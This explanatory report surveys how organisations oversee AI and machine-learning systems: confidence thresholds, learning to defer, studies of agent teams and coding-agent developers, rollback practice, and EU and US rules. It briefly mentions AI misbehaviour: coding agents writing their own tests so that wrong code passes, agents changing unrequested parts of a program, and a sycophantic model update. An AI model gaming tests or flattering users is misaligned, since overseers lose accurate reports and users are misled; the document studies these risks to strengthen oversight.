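Many of the faults that call for a rollback or a repair can produce wrong answers in which the model is confident. A wrong date in the code that prepares a credit model's inputs, like the one at Equifax, may not lower the model's confidence. A latent defect may not lower it either, since a model trained on few gig workers may be confident that they are bad risks. An operator can raise the confidence threshold for accepting answers without review, which means more reviews, but it also needs to check a random sample of the accepted cases. *A Framework for Optimizing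 Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* recommends checking, before choosing a threshold, that the scores are calibrated, so that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The operator would have to repeat the check after each update and whenever the incoming cases change.

Learning to defer is meant to improve on a fixed threshold by also predicting how well the person will do. For example, a credit model might have a 70% chance of being right about one applicant, and the loan officer a 60% chance. For another applicant, the model might have an 85% chance, and the officer, who can telephone the employer, a 95% chance. A threshold of 80% would send the first applicant to the officer and leave the second to the model, for an average accuracy of 72.5%. A system that had learned to defer would leave the first to the model and send the second to the officer, for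 an average of 82.5%.

To predict how accurately reviewers will decide a case, the system needs records of their decisions on many past cases whose correct answers later became known. Lenders have such records only for loans they made. The predictions also go out of date when experienced staff leave, or when reviewers change how they work because they see only the cases the system sends them.

### Gains with practising experts

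In these experiments, only the gain from heatmaps came entirely from practising experts, of whom there were six. Warnings clearly helped students and online participants, and the early success of cognitive forcing was with online workers. Warnings and judging first produced no clear gain when doctors or radiologists took part. The READY result used realistic hospital cases but no human reviewers.

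An employer can run its own trial by showing a warning or an explanation to a random half of its existing reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70% takes about 350 planted errors in each half, by the sample-size formula used earlier for regressions. Ten loan officers who together see 32 planted errors a day would need about 22 working days, or longer if some officers are much better than others. The employer should also give both halves outputs that it knows are right, because otherwise it can't tell whether the warning or explanation improved reviewers' judgement or just made them object more often.

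## What organisations do and what the law requires

Companies that run AI agents rely heavily on people to check the results, often without a fixed set of test cases. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, carried out between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover the 86 agents in use or on trial with real users. Three quarters of the teams interviewed had no set of tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Such a team may learn only from its users that an update has broken something.

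### Short runs and human checks

In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked outputs for correctness in 74% of cases, and 52% of respondents used another language model as a judge.

The 74% comes from only 31 answers, so even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Respondents could also name several methods, so the figure doesn't show that human judgement was the main one, although the paper's summary suggests it was. The 74% may include cases where experts judged test answers during development and never saw a live output. The figure for steps is also ambiguous, because an agent that answers a question in four steps and then waits for the next question has stopped for a person without anyone approving anything.

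In one team interviewed, an agent recommends repairs to live systems and engineers carry them out. Another team's agent can read the live systems and write bug reports but can't change anything, so a wrong report wastes an engineer's time without causing a failure. This protection doesn't depend on how carefully the engineer reads the report. Two teams have a second model rate its confidence in each answer. Experts then review the answers with low ratings and a random sample of those with high ratings, which gives them some chance of finding errors the second model missed.

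Some teams also keep an older model running beside its successor to keep their agents working, because a newer model can break prompts and tests built around the old one. This also gives them a version to return to.

Two thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, so a short wait for approval might not bother their users much. But about a quarter served tens of thousands of people a day or more, and at that volume few teams could have someone approve every output.

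Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through agent-building events, a university course and professional networks, and analysed only agents that had reached users. Teams whose agents failed before reaching users may have worked differently. Pan and colleagues present their results as evidence of how practitioners approach the work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### How developers oversee coding agents

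*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews held in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched it work and did most of their checking at the end. Their effort on plans is consistent with Anthropic's records, in which Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts.

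When an agent went wrong partway through a task, correcting it often didn't help. One developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This is a small rollback, and it works if the restart undoes any changes the agent has made.

Developers found the final review hard because they hadn't written the code. Each repair also meant another review, since the agent might have changed other parts of the program at the same time. To save effort, they used four shortcuts:

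- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

The second shortcut depends on the quality of the tests. If the agent misunderstood the task and also wrote the tests, wrong code can pass them. One developer therefore wanted people to take full responsibility for the tests, even if nobody read the code.

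The fourth shortcut removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answer more if they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence, but two models can miss the same mistake, as Litvak's AI checkers did.

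Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and the developers were more careful when the stakes were higher. Some let agents run freely on prototypes, while one read and approved every line that would go into a larger system. But the interviews don't measure how many faults the shortcuts let through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they may have had less reason to watch them than someone whose agent works for hours.

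### How many teams can roll back

The evidence on rollback is older and less direct. For *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning*, Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2020) asked 313 practitioners how fully their teams had adopted 29 recommended practices. The table shows where the practices most relevant to rollback ranked, with 1 as the most widely adopted.

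| Practice | Rank out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Keep versions of data, models, settings and training code | 3 |
| Continuously monitor deployed models | 12 |
| Roll back models automatically | 13 |
| Deploy models automatically | 15 |
| Log each prediction with its model version and inputs | 19 |
| Run a new model beside the old one without using its outputs | 25 |

Averaged over all 29 practices, about 47% of respondents said their team had mostly or completely adopted a practice. Automatic rollback ranked near the middle, so its share was probably around half. Fewer teams seem to have logged which model version made each prediction. Some teams could therefore presumably restore an old model but not identify the people affected by the faulty one.

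The respondents included people in research labs, some of whom built only prototypes, and a lot has changed since 2020. A team might also have reported having automatic rollback without ever testing it under full traffic.

SE-ML, the project behind the survey, recommends automatic rollback for every machine-learning system in use. *Enable Automatic Roll Backs for Production Models* applies this advice to cases where a change in the input data has made the model worse. The advice is doubtful for such drift, which usually calls for retraining.

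A team that can roll back a model may still not know when to do it. Shankar and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers, some of whom kept an old or simple model ready as a fallback. One team retrained its model every day so that a bad one would last no more than a day. But engineers described so many false alarms that staff ignored or silenced them. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Rolling back on such alerts would often replace a sound model with a weaker one.

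Some of these engineers also doubted the value of human approval before release. They reviewed each other's code because it was accepted practice, but one thought that reviewers might catch only minor errors.

A more recent survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), asked 91 practitioners how long they took to find and resolve a fault. About 40% said three days or more, and 16% said less than a day. Respondents named rollback and retraining among the remedies for poor model performance. The reported times include both noticing a fault and repairing it, so they can't show how much time a faster rollback would save.

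### What people cannot report about their own work

In the same survey, 77% of practitioners said that they monitored their live systems. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) found that organisations monitored fewer than 40% of their models after deployment. The first figure is a share of practitioners and the second is a share of models, so the difference doesn't show that monitoring nearly doubled in a year. Someone who monitors one of their five models would count towards the 77%.

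Naveed and colleagues found that about three quarters of practitioners who monitored their systems had encountered faults in them, compared with about half of those who didn't. Monitoring probably reveals faults that other teams miss, though some teams may have begun monitoring because of a fault. Ranking organisations by the number of faults they report could therefore make those that monitor least look the most reliable.

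Human review has the same problem. A manager can report that someone approves every output, but neither the manager nor the approver knows what share of errors the approver catches unless somebody has measured it. People also misjudge how they reached a decision. In Anthropic's trial with data analysts, most repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, but few mentioned the agent.

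### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

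Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is software that remotely identifies people by their faces or other biometric data. With some exemptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Other articles cover what happens after a failure. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Under Article 26, a deployer (the organisation that uses the system) with reason to think that the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A rollback could meet the duty to correct, but only if the earlier version complies. If both versions have the same latent defect, the provider has to repair or withdraw the system.

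These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed most of them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review lists credit assessment and employment among the uses affected. For high-risk AI built into products, including many medical devices, Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a European lender can therefore use a credit model without meeting Article 14, although data protection law already applies.

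### Whether a duty to be aware can be enforced

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch between who has the duty and what causes automation bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and time, which also affect how readily people follow a machine. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should still read Article 26 as covering the causes that deployers control.

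Laux and Ruschemeier consider a sentence in the manual warning of automation bias insufficient for a provider to comply with Article 14, because the article requires oversight to be effective. The experiments on warnings support this view, since a general warning had little or no clear effect in some tests.

Proving a breach would be hard, because awareness is a state of mind and one wrong approval can't show why the reviewer approved. A court would need a pattern of decisions or an experiment, and recreating the reviewers' working conditions would make an experiment expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the records, for example of how long reviewers spent on each decision. The 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each claim would be strong evidence of this kind.

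Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. In one example, the provider of a hiring system treats its results as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, but the employer's reviewer may still judge the selection fair because, with groups this small, picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio, so a court would struggle to decide whether the reviewer had deferred to the system or made a defensible judgement.

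The duty could also lead a provider to design its system to encourage objections, to show that people don't follow it blindly. Reviewers would then reject correct outputs more often, which would harm the deployer and people such as borrowers with sound applications. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI in general, including their tendency to distrust it.

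They also point to a gap in the Act's coverage. A system in a listed field can escape the high-risk class if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But automation bias can lead people to defer to a system that was only meant to support their decisions, so that in practice the system makes them. Article 14 would not apply, because the provider had classed the system as low-risk.

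### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, state their view and contest the decision.

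In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA calculated scores and lenders decided whether to grant loans, so it could argue that it made no decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

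Under the ruling, the score's actual influence matters more than the employee's formal power. Outsiders can hardly measure that influence, and override rates alone don't reveal it. A lender could test it by giving its officers old applications, some with altered scores. If their decisions followed the altered scores, the officers would be adding little.

In November 2025, in a proposal separate from the AI Omnibus, the European Commission suggested rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". A token sign-off does not meet that standard, but regulators and courts must decide how much involvement does.

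### American guidance on changes and shutdown

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, concentrates on changes to a model. A maker normally needs new permission for a significant change to a device. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI device can ask for permission for future changes when it first applies, by submitting a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks. If a change fails its tests, the maker should record the failure and not release the change.

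Such a plan sets the pass mark before anyone has a reason to excuse a disappointing result. OpenAI had no preset pass mark for sycophancy in April 2025. But a plan can cover only changes that the maker foresaw, and it will not stop a faulty update if nobody thought to include a test for the fault.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deals more directly with switching systems off. It advises organisations to have ways to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results don't fit its intended use, and to make clear who is responsible for doing so. Knight Capital had no such procedure in 2012. The framework doesn't set a loss limit or a deadline, so each organisation has to choose figures that suit its own system.

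### Green's case against mandatory oversight

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green makes the best-known argument against relying on such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and others require the official's involvement to be meaningful.

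Green argues that all of these human oversight policies assume people can tell good advice from bad, which they mostly can't. The evidence suggests that officials don't do this reliably, and that explanations and training help little. The policies also make matters worse, because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

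Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

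Later experiments have mostly strengthened the first part of the argument. The second part is harder to test, because a review of policy texts can show what the drafters assumed but not whether agencies would have rejected faulty tools without a promise of oversight.

Requiring proof in advance has drawbacks too. The proof would have to cover the agency's own reviewers and the model's own errors, and an update can change which errors the model makes. Delay also keeps the existing process in place, and that process may be worse. A court with judges like those Angelova and colleagues studied might keep making poorer decisions while it waited for proof of good oversight. An agency could reduce this harm by testing the tool and its reviewers on past cases while the old process continues.

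### What a person can add with a modest catch rate

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Someone who has lost a benefit or been refused a loan may want to explain what happened, get an answer and know who is responsible. A model can process a statement, but it can't be disciplined or made to explain its decision in court. An official can also learn facts that no database contains, such as that a missed payment followed a death in the family.

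Reviewers with limited accuracy are more useful for hearing appeals than for routine approval. The earlier model gets 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong. If every error harms the person concerned, and 40% of those people appeal along with 2% of everyone else, reviewers receive 276 cases, of which 80 (29%) are wrong. With a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, they correct 48 decisions and wrongly overturn about 10 correct ones. The total falls from 200 errors to 162, whereas reviewing all 10,000 decisions would have raised it to 570.

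Appeals help only the people who make them. In this example, 120 of the people wronged by the model's decisions never appeal, and they may be the ones with the least time, money or confidence. An agency would therefore need to check a random sample of uncontested decisions as well. It would also need to give the person who hears appeals enough time and authority to change the result.

Information that is not in the data helps only if people use it well. The child-welfare hotline workers seem to have used it well, but the weaker bail judges did not.

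This reply gives a good reason to keep a person in the process even where that person catches few of the model's errors, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to treating the person's presence as evidence that the tool is safe. A government could guarantee everyone a hearing before an official with the power to reverse the decision, and separately require the agency to prove that the model is accurate enough without that official's review.
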